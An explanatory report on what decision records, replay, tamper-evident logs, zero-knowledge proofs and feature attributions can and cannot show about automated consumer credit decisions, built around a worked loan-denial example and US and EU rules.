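# Audit trails and explanation tools for automated consumer decisions: what they can and cannot reveal when models learn

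## How an automated consumer decision is made and who asks about it

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a model's output determines or materially shapes. Lenders use models to decide who gets a loan and at what rate. Insurers and landlords use them to assess applicants, and banks use them to choose which accounts to freeze for suspected fraud. Each model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases. It turns facts about a new person into a number, and the company acts on that number, often within seconds.

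An automated consumer decision can leave a record of the data, model and result, as the company stored them. It can also come with an explanation of why the model produced that result. Public trust in these decisions is low. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* draws on an autumn 2025 survey of 4,073 US adults. Three in four respondents were at least somewhat worried about biased or unfair results when financial companies use AI, and only 8% thought current law protects them well enough. Whether records and explanations can address these concerns depends on how a decision is made. Consumer credit is the easiest place to examine this because US law requires lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down.

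### From application to notice

Suppose a woman applies online for a personal loan. She enters her income, her employer and the amount she wants. The lender requests her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders and sells reports on individuals. The file lists her accounts with their opening dates, balances and limits, any late payments, and recent checks by other lenders to which she applied for credit.

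For most credit models, software first condenses an applicant's file into features, the measured quantities that the model uses as inputs. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) gives the example of twelve months of bank activity, which a lender might reduce to average income, how much that income fluctuates, regular commitments, the frequency of overdrafts and the money left each month after essentials. The model compares this combination with past borrowers whose repayments or defaults the lender already knows. Most of this comparison happens during training, when a program adjusts the model's weights until its forecasts fit the past borrowers as well as they can. Scoring a new applicant then requires only arithmetic.

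Four features matter for this applicant. Her credit history is short, and her utilization, the share of her card limits that she has borrowed, is high. She also has a delinquency (a late or missed payment) and several recent inquiries (checks by other lenders).

The model's output is the log-odds of default. If *p* is the probability that the applicant fails to repay, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% gives log-odds of 0, while 12% gives odds of about 0.136 and log-odds of about −2. Higher log-odds mean a riskier applicant. Modellers like this scale because they can add separate effects on it. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

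The lender's formula starts at −8 for a clean file. It adds 4 if a short history and high utilization occur together, and nothing if only one of them is present. It adds 3 for a delinquency and 2.5 for recent inquiries. The applicant has all four:

| What the model has counted so far | Log-odds | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| Clean file | −8 | 0.03% |
| Short history and high utilization together (+4) | −4 | 1.8% |
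| Delinquency (+3) | −1 | 27% |
| Recent inquiries (+2.5) | 1.5 | 82% |

The 4, the 3, the 2.5 and the misreported utilization entry discussed below come from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, November 2026). The paper's example has no starting score, cutoff or applicant, so the −8, the −2 that follows and the woman are added here for illustration. An 82% forecast would be extreme for a real borrower, but the round numbers keep the sums easy.

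The table also shows that a delinquency adds 3 points to the log-odds in any file, but its effect on the probability depends on what else is in the file. It would raise the probability from 0.03% to 0.7% for an otherwise clean file, but raises it from 1.8% to 27% for this applicant.

The lender turns scores into decisions by setting a cutoff. This lender denies anyone who scores above −2, which corresponds to a forecast risk of about 12%. The lender chooses the cutoff itself rather than getting it from training. It weighs the losses on bad loans against the income from good ones, and it can move the cutoff quickly without changing the model. A model version therefore has to mean the exact model, settings and cutoff in force when the lender decided. Version 1 is the formula above with its cutoff of −2. The applicant's score of 1.5 is well above that cutoff. Some lenders have an employee review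 the score before the decision, but here the software denies her by itself, and the lender files the inputs, version, score, cutoff and time as a decision record.

A US creditor that denies credit must then send an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons, a duty that Shanklin and colleagues trace to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, points out in a letter to Congress that a lender cannot meet this duty by writing that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that if a consumer report contributed to the denial, the lender must also name the company that supplied it. For this applicant, the bureau's name may be the most useful part of the notice, because her utilization entry is a reporting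 error and her real utilization is low. With the correct figure, the 4 points disappear, her score falls to −2.5, a risk of about 8%, and the lender approves her.

Nobody has noticed the mistake, because the lender's software had only the bureau's figures and calculated correctly from them, and the applicant has not seen those figures. The feature also makes the mistake a little harder to trace, since high utilization can come from a large balance or a small limit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that when lenders derive denial reasons from a block of revolving-credit data (cards and similar accounts), a large share of the blame for the block does not show whether the balance or the limit is responsible. To find the mistake, someone has to check the entries in the file.

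### Too complex to read, or kept secret

People often call models like these black boxes, which can mean two different things. A model can be too complex for anyone to understand, even with every number in it visible. Or its owner can keep it secret, though the few people with access may understand it easily. The National Consumer Law Center's letter warns of "black boxes" in general and asks for models that are both transparent and explainable. The request is sensible, but the letter doesn't distinguish between secrecy and complexity.

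Affirm, which lends to shoppers at the checkout, uses a model of the complex kind. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) describes a system, live at US checkouts since September 2026, that learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history as well as from summary measures. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network also used in today's language models. An engineer who inspects every weight in such a network will generally find none that stands for "late payment" the way the 3 does in version 1.

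Version 1 has the opposite problem. It is short enough to fit on an index card and takes no expertise to apply, but the lender does not publish it, so the applicant cannot check her score.

Secrecy and complexity call for different remedies. If the lender published version 1, the applicant could do the sum herself, whereas a shopper would learn almost nothing from Affirm's weights if they were published. Explanation tools mainly address complexity, by reducing a model's behaviour on one file to something a person can understand. They do little about secrecy, because when a lender runs its own tool on its own hidden model and posts the result, the applicant has to take both the tool and the model on trust. Rights of access and independent testing address secrecy, but they can leave an inspector with a model that nobody can read. A lender that buys its scores from a vendor may itself know little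 more about the formula than its customers do.

### Models that hold still and models that change

A fixed model gives the same score for the same inputs until its owner replaces it. The simple scorecards that lenders have long used can work this way, and so does version 1 until the lender changes it. Other owners refit the model on a schedule, such as every quarter, using loans whose outcomes they have learned since the last refit. The model does not change between refits. The weights of a continuously updated model shift as new outcomes arrive, so the model that scores one applicant at noon may differ slightly from the one that scored her neighbour at eleven. A learning system is one whose model the company retrains or updates while it is in use, on a schedule or continuously. Its difference from a fixed model starts to matter when someone asks about a decision after the model has changed.

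Credit models suit scheduled retraining because borrowers take months to default, so the outcomes needed for retraining arrive slowly. Fraud detection gives quicker feedback, since a customer may dispute a payment within days, so there is more to gain from frequent updates. These are only incentives, and it is hard to tell from outside how a given company updates its models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters and supervises national banks, observed in December 2025 that some banks were deploying sophisticated models to improve credit underwriting, detect fraud in real time and personalize service, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). "Real time" here describes how fast a model produces a result, which doesn't show how often the bank changes the model.

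Affirm shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model changes between decisions. PYMNTS's *Affirm Bets on Where Borrowers Are Headed* (2026) presents the company's new underwriting model as learning from every purchase and repayment. That could mean that the model's weights change with each transaction, or that Affirm occasionally retrains it on the accumulated transactions. In a January 2026 product announcement, Affirm described making a new decision at every purchase, based on the purchase, the shopper's credit history and past payments to Affirm, and, for some customers, balances and cash-flow trends in a linked bank account. A fixed model could do all of this. A shopper's score could fall between Monday and Friday because her bank balance fell, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

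When a bank uses a language model hosted by a vendor, it sends text to the vendor's computers and gets text back, and the vendor decides when the model changes. Consumers meet such models mostly as chatbots that answer questions or give financial advice. Consumer Reports notes that the makers of the major general-purpose chat tools release new versions several times a year, so a bank that builds on one has a changing system even if it has never retrained anything. In lending, the reported uses tend to involve companies rather than consumers. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes AI tools that score business borrowers and draft the memos that loan committees read. A similar memo about a consumer would count as an automated decision if it materially shaped the outcome, even with a loan officer's signature.

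In April 2026 three US bank regulators, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage models. The new guidance, introduced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers statistical models, including those that banks buy from vendors, but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-moving. It therefore applies to a credit score that a bank buys from a vendor but not to a language model bought the same way. This difference may matter less in practice than it seems, because the guidance is not enforceable and the agencies will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

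### Three parties, three questions

The applicant wants to know whether the denial was wrong and what she can do about it. The National Consumer Law Center similarly says that people must have a chance to find and fix errors, or else to improve their prospects. These two aims require different information. Contestation is an attempt to have a past decision reversed because it was wrong. To contest the denial, she needs to learn that the lender counted her utilization as high when it is low. Recourse is a way to get a better decision in future by changing her circumstances, for instance by letting old inquiries age before she applies again. Advice about recourse would serve her badly here, because she would spend months trying to improve her file when one entry in it needs correcting.

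A regulator asks whether the system is lawful, and looks at many decisions at once. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework issued in November 2026 for the agency's examiners, covers banks' use of AI in credit decisions, fraud detection and other ordinary business. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explains that the agency uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, following an executive order. The framework has sixteen components, including compliance, vendor risk, performance monitoring, testing, and documentation and auditability. An examiner who worked through them at this lender might find a sensible formula, one cutoff for everybody and a notice for every denial, but none of that would reveal one wrong utilization figure. Whether a system is lawful is a separate question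 from whether it was right about a particular borrower.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework for roughly this reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports its complaint that the OCC did not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The framework does leave this gap, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons whatever the framework contains. A denied borrower could fairly want OCC examiners to check whether the reasons banks send out are accurate.

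Finally, the company asks whether the model is working. Its analysts compare forecasts with outcomes, checking, for example, whether about 5% of the borrowers to whom version 1 gave a 5% chance of default did default. They also watch profit, losses and any change in the kind of people who apply. The April guidance includes such outcomes analysis in model validation. But the analysis covers only people who received loans. The applicant was denied, so the lender will never see a result that contradicts its 82% forecast. If version 1 denies a thousand people because of bad bureau entries, its forecasts for the borrowers it approved can look as accurate as before.

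## What a decision record can prove

The decision record that the lender filed when it turned the applicant down has six fields. With an invented date, it looks like this:

| Field | Entry for the applicant | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Short history, high utilization, delinquency and recent inquiries all present, from the bureau file received that day | Nobody can redo the sum |
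| Model version | Version 1: start at −8, then add 4, 3 and 2.5 under the stated conditions | Nobody knows which sum to do |
| Output | 1.5, a forecast risk of 82% | A rerun has nothing to match |
| Cutoff | −2, deny above it | The score does not lead to a decision |
| Time | 2 March 2026, 14:07 | Nobody can tell which version or bureau file should have applied |
| Human action | None | A reader may assume that an employee looked at the case |

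The record lists the cutoff separately, although it is part of the model version, because the lender can change it without changing the formula. A reviewer needs to know the policy in force on the day of the decision as well as the score. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a classifier that can defer a case instead of answering yes or no, and that stores the threshold with every prediction for the same reason.

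An audit trail is the ordered set of such records and of changes to the system, kept so that others can check them. Companies often have the parts of a trail but haven't put them together. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) compared more than 25 existing formats for logging decisions and found that none joined the model's output, the business rules, the exchanges with other systems and the human approvals in one record. This is not surprising, because Solozobov chose the criteria and was proposing a format that meets them, but scattered records are still a real problem. At this lender, the scoring software might log the 1.5, a separate rules program might log the −2, and the bureau file might not be logged at all.

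### Running the decision again

Replay, the natural test of whether a record is complete, means running the recorded inputs through the recorded model version to see whether it returns the same output. For the applicant, the score is −8 + 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 1.5, which is above −2, so version 1 denies her again. If the lender had failed to store her utilization and the software treated the gap as "not high", the rerun would give −2.5 and an approval, and the mismatch would show that the record was incomplete.

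A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch. A version with a cutoff of −1 would also have denied her, so an examiner should compare scores as well as decisions. Scores can also match by coincidence, since a formula that added the 4 points for high utilization regardless of the length of the credit history would also give this applicant 1.5. To tell the two formulas apart, the examiner has to replay other people's records, including some with high utilization and a long history.

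Replaying a decision on its recorded inputs is also different from asking a model to invent a rationale afterwards, a distinction that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes. If a bank's language model drafted a memo in March recommending a denial, and an employee asks it in October why, the model will generate new text that may have little to do with what happened in March.

Replay can fail even when nobody has changed the model. A common cause is missing preprocessing code, which condenses a bureau file into features. Suppose the lender stored her raw file and version 1, but not the code that decides how many years count as a "short" history. If the lender has since changed that cutoff, a rerun from the raw file might classify her history as long, drop the 4 points and approve her.

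Outside data can also change between the decision and the replay. Suppose the bureau corrects her utilization in April and the lender then replays the March decision by requesting her file again. The score comes back as −2.5. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) treats a rerun against live data and a rerun against a frozen copy of the old responses as tests of different things. The frozen copy tests whether the lender followed version 1 in March. The live request tests what version 1 would do with today's file. That result would favor the applicant, but it is no use for auditing the March decision.

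*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading systems, points out that an auditor who gets a different answer cannot tell whether the cause was randomness, a changed model version or a changed input unless the record includes the version and its configuration.

### When the same model gives a different answer

Computers round most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

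Rounding doesn't affect version 1, because a computer can store −8, 4, 3 and 2.5 exactly. A larger credit model might return 1.500001 on one machine and 1.499999 on another, but that difference could change the decision only for someone whose score was almost exactly at the cutoff, and this applicant's score is 3.5 points away. A lender can state how close a replayed score must be to the original to count as a match.

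Small differences matter more when a model generates text, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each choice affects all later ones. At a setting called temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, which should make its output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed.

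The answers varied because of other traffic on the server, even though the model and the request stayed the same. Servers process several users' requests together to save time, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the result, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

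*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of graphics chips affect the output, as batch size does. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran small language models in two common 16-bit number formats on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and the task. For one model with 3 billion parameters, switching formats changed whether the final answer was right on 19% of school mathematics problems. An auditor whose copy of the model runs in the other format could therefore fail to reproduce an accurate log.

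A bank that runs its own model can record the chips, number format and software, and use the slower arithmetic. A bank that rents a model from a vendor usually controls none of this. Its best protection is to store the generated text, so that a reviewer can at least read what the loan officer read. The reviewer still has to rely on the log to establish where the text came from.

How closely two runs agree also depends on what the auditor compares. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of language-model agents (models that look things up and act through other software) on invented compliance and data-repair cases. One agent reached the same decision in every trial on 84% of its cases, but made the same lookups in the same order on only 26%. Perfect agreement also becomes rarer with more trials. A system that gives its usual answer 90% of the time, and one alternative otherwise, will give the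 same answer every time in 73% of cases over three trials and in about 43% over eight.

In those experiments, when an agent's decision varied between trials, the logging program rewrote the log and left the lookup results blank, so the records were poorest for the cases that most needed inspection.

### Showing that nobody has edited the record

To make a lender look better after a complaint, an employee might change the applicant's log entry from "human action: none" to a description of a review that never took place. Replaying the decision would not catch this, because the edit doesn't affect the score.

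The usual defence starts with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint covers the previous fingerprint as well as the entry itself. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, uses the standard formula:

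*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is the new record, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, ‖ means "joined to" and *H* is the hash function. The employee's edit changes fingerprint 500. Fingerprint 501 was computed from the old fingerprint 500, so it no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A checker recomputes the chain from the start and stops at the first mismatch.

The employee can hide the change by recomputing every fingerprint from 500 onward. An ordinary computer can do this for a million entries in seconds, and the doctored chain will be internally consistent. The lender therefore has to send the latest fingerprint to someone else at regular intervals. If a regulator or timestamping service holds last night's fingerprint, the doctored chain will not match it. A second copy in the lender's own building gives much less protection. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory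 system for AI agents, keeps such a copy on the same machine as the log and describes it as an aid to integrity rather than a remote anchor of trust. *Mandato* sends its checkpoints to an outside timestamping authority.

With a chain, the applicant would need the whole log to check that her own entry is in it. A Merkle tree solves this. The lender hashes each record to get a fingerprint, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one fingerprint, the root, remains. With 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, this takes 20 rounds. To prove that her record is in the tree, the lender gives her the 20 fingerprints she needs to recompute the root, one from each round. She hashes her record, combines the result with the first fingerprint and hashes the pair, then does the same with each remaining fingerprint and compares the final result with the root that the outside party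 holds. With SHA-256, the 20 fingerprints take up 640 bytes and contain no readable information about other borrowers.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that tamper-evident logs predate current AI systems. Certificate Transparency, the public log of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves, relies on Merkle trees. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which proofs for a log of 80 million events take 3 kilobytes.

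Omissions are hard to rule out. *Mandato* promises that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the operator. This is right for entries that were in the log when the lender lodged a fingerprint, since removing one would break the match, but it can't be right for a decision the lender never logged. Drawing on work by Zhao and colleagues, Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that a record written only by the audited company cannot establish that nothing is missing. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. Checking for omissions requires a count from another source. In consumer credit, the bureau could supply one because it logs the lender's requests for files, and an auditor could look for requests that have no matching decision.

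### Proving which model ran without revealing it

Replay requires the model, which lenders prefer to keep secret. Cryptography offers a way around this that starts with a commitment, a value the lender publishes to fix its model without revealing it. The lender cannot later swap in another model. A plain fingerprint would not hide a model as simple as version 1, because a rival could hash millions of plausible formulas and see which one matched. The lender therefore mixes in a secret random number *r*, so the commitment to a model *m* is *c* = Com(*m*; *r*).

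A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the model in the envelope produced a particular output from particular inputs, and reveals nothing more about the model than the output itself does. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe the usual method. The lender first writes the model as additions and multiplications. Version 1 is already close to this form:

score = −8 + 4*su* + 3*d* + 2.5*i*

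The letter *s* stands for a short history, *u* for high utilization, *d* for a delinquency and *i* for recent inquiries. Each is 1 if the applicant has the feature and 0 if not, so the product *su* is 1 only when the applicant has both a short history and high utilization. The lender encodes the values in this calculation as polynomials and commits to them. The checker then picks random points and asks for the polynomials' values there. Two different polynomials of degree *n* in one variable can agree at most at *n* points, so the check would almost certainly catch a lender that had altered a step. For a large network, the checker works back layer by layer from the output to the input. Random masking keeps the answers from revealing the weights.

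Even if a proof reveals nothing beyond the output, the outputs themselves can reveal a small model. If the lender sent every applicant an exact score with a proof, applicants with different files could pool their scores and work out the model's parameters (−8, 4, 3 and 2.5) by subtraction. The lender would reveal less by proving only that a score is above the cutoff.

The computation a proof needs depends heavily on the size of the model. *DiFR* (2025), which develops less computationally demanding checks for language models, reviewed earlier measurements and judged zero-knowledge proofs impractical for language models in production. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed a more specialized system, zkLLM. Among smaller models, *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) studied XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs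 of many small decision trees and suits tables of financial data. It proved that the lender had trained the committed model properly on a committed set of data, which is harder than proving a single score.

| Model | What the prover shows | Time to prove | Measurements in |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 100 trees, about 30,000 credit-card customers | The whole training run | 22 to 38 minutes | Melissaris and colleagues |
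| GPT-2 (124 million parameters in its smallest version) | Processing of 64 tokens | 148 seconds | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | One inference, with zkLLM | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | One token, with a general-purpose tool | about 2,646 seconds | *DiFR* |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | One pass, with zkLLM | 803 seconds, plus 986 to commit | *DiFR* |

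GPT-2 took under a tenth of a second to generate the response whose proof took 148 seconds, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Sanjaya and colleagues made proving up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the proof into parts that run in parallel. Even if that full speedup applied here, the proof would take more than 200 times as long as the response. Checking a proof is much faster, taking 2.36 seconds for the 388-second proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a lighter protocol that commits to a calculation in about 6 milliseconds, but it reveals some of the model's weights to the checker, which a secretive lender may not accept.

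These models are tiny compared with the best language models of 2026, and it would be impractical for a bank to prove how one of those drafted a memo. For ordinary credit scoring, though, a lender needs to prove the training of a model version only once, and half an hour is a reasonable time for that. Melissaris and colleagues consider training much harder to certify than a single prediction. Their system is a research prototype, and the run on credit-card customers' data exchanged 61 gigabytes between prover and checker, but the computing resources required are no longer a good reason to dismiss such proofs for credit models.

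### What lenders have to keep

US and EU record-keeping rules require much less than this. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor to keep the following for 25 months after notifying a consumer: the application, the other recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice and the statement of reasons. If the lender notified this applicant on 2 March 2026, it has to keep her file until 2 April 2028, or longer if it learns that it is under investigation. She has up to five years to sue, so the lender can lawfully discard the evidence well before her time to sue runs out.

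The retention rule does not mention model versions. The formula is arguably part of the information used to evaluate the applicant, but a lender could keep her file, notice and score, discard the model version that produced the score, and believe it had complied. An examiner could not then replay the decision.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about automatic logs. It treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Under Article 12, as Solozobov quotes it, such systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require both the system's provider and the company that uses it to keep the logs for at least six months. Solozobov describes these logs as tamper-resistant, but the quoted articles don't require this. Article 12 lists three purposes for the logs: spotting risks and substantial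 modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. A log could serve all three without enough detail to replay one person's loan decision.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list. It also exempts private companies' systems already in use by that date until their design changes significantly. A European lender that launches a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties, and the provision does not specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

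Technical standards are meant to fill in the details, but they are also late. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, while a European companion, EN 18229-1, was still out for comment. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft covers how to identify which events to log and which the system's user should monitor. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the publication date for the international standard's European edition, which would leave companies less than six months to adopt it.

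### A sound record of a wrong decision

Suppose that this lender does everything well. It stores every field, lodges its fingerprints with a regulator every night and keeps version 1 in working order. The applicant's record then looks like this:

| Property | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Has anyone changed the record since the lender lodged its fingerprint? | No |
| Reproducibility | Do the recorded inputs and version 1 return the recorded score? | Yes, 1.5 |
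| Accuracy of inputs | Were the inputs true of her? | No, her utilization is low |
| Justification | Were the formula and cutoff good grounds for refusing her? | The record has no answer |

The lender and its auditor can establish integrity and reproducibility from the log, the model and the lodged fingerprint, but those materials will not reveal the bureau's mistake about her utilization. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm only that version 1 turns the false figure into 1.5. The evidence that the figure is wrong is in her card statements. If the record names the bureau, the account and the date behind each input, she knows which statement to fetch and where to send it.

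To test how much an automatic check of a record's format can catch, Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with a single defect. The check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were blank. The results show that a "valid" record may contain very little, but they don't measure how often real records go wrong, because Brandes built both the format and the defects.

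Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable* uses an invented case to show that establishing a decision's accuracy does not establish that it is justified. Mei Lau needs a monthly income of 30,000 Hong Kong dollars to qualify for a loan, and has exactly that: 24,000 in salary and 6,000 from a services contract. In one version, the bank's software mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts. The refusal notice names the excluded payments, so she can explain what they are, and a reviewer withdraws the ground for refusal. In the other version, the software correctly excludes the payments because the bank does not count income from contracts that the client can end on less than 90 days' notice, and Lau's client can end hers on 30. Lau accepts this but asks why a short notice period should exclude the whole 6,000. The reviewer has the rule but no reason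 for it, and rerunning the calculation would not provide one.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly distinguishes logs that let someone replay a decision from logs that let someone judge whether the model was fit for its purpose. An explicit duty to give reasons does not always produce the information needed for that judgment. EU law requires online platforms to explain why they remove content, but 18 of the 25 statements Brandes examined, each from a different platform, had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule.

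The applicant's record has the same gap. It lists the 4, the 3 and the 2.5, but does not include the reasons why a short history with high utilization should get 4 points or why the lender sets its cutoff at a 12% risk. It also leaves out the principal reasons that the lender has to put in her notice, so the lender has to derive them from the score.

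## Feature attributions and the reasons on a denial notice

The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant that it has turned her down. It can give its reasons then or tell her that she has a right to ask for them. These notice rules are part of Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes. The CFPB's official interpretation of the rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, explains what counts as a reason.

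### What a lender has to write

The principal reasons on the notice must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. But the lender must disclose any factor that was a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to credit, such as the age of the applicant's car. The interpretation sets no number of reasons, though it describes more than four as unlikely to help.

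A notice to this applicant could therefore list only "delinquency" and "recent inquiries", with no figures, though most people would expect more from an explanation. The rules are stricter about accuracy than about detail. A lender may not tick the closest reason on the CFPB's sample form if its model did not use that factor.

The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. A lender that automatically denies anyone who has declared bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the scoring model but an employee then turns her down, the reasons must come from the employee's review. For this applicant, they must come from version 1.

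Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score must also disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. According to the interpretation, disclosing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the denial. A bureau's score and a lender's own model can weigh the same file differently, so the key factors may not match the reasons for denial. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that the act requires landlords to identify the company that supplied a report, but not to give reasons for rejecting a tenant.

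The interpretation describes two example methods for selecting the principal reasons. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for that factor. One method uses the average among applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either.

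Both examples suit a traditional scorecard, in which each factor earns points separately and a higher total is better. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of history and 30 for utilization, while applicants who barely passed got an average of 25 and 35. Length of history is the first reason for denial, because the applicant is 15 points short on it and only 5 short on utilization. This method is harder to apply to Version 1, because 4 of its points belong to a pair of factors, and neither example shows how to rank a pair.

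### What the CFPB changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB once gave lenders with complex models more specific guidance. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency took the position that the law does not permit a lender to use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand one's own model is no defence. An endnote added that explanations computed after the fact only approximate a model, and that the lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covered the sample forms. In a passage that the National Consumer Law Center quotes, the agency warned that specific reasons matter particularly when a model uses data from outside the application and credit file, since consumers may not expect such data to count.

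The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew together, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) noted that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. NCLC (2025) observed that the agency's justifications, such as its plan to leave most enforcement to others, did not concern the merits of any particular document. The duty survives the withdrawal because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. However, borrowers have lost an official statement that complexity does not excuse lenders from this duty, and the CFPB is probably no longer inclined to enforce it.

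On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, as its *12 CFR Part 1002* page confirms. Under that test, a neutral-looking lending practice could count as discrimination if it disproportionately harmed people of, for example, one race or sex, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The rule took effect on 21 July. The CFPB page still lists adverse action notification among the subjects the regulation covers, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the notice provisions among the parts left untouched.

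The National Fair Housing Alliance has challenged the rule in federal court in Washington. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on 29 October. The rule did not change the notice provisions, so the applicant's right to reasons does not depend on either case.

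### Dividing a score among its inputs

To write the notice, the lender has to turn a single score into a short list of factors. A feature attribution does this by giving each input a share of the difference between the person's score and the score of a reference profile. The reference profile is an applicant used for comparison, who may be real or invented. LIME and Shapley values are two well-known ways to produce these attributions.

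Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It approximates the model near one case with a linear formula, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and scores each one with the real model. It then fits the formula to those scores, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original, and reports the fitted weights as the explanation.

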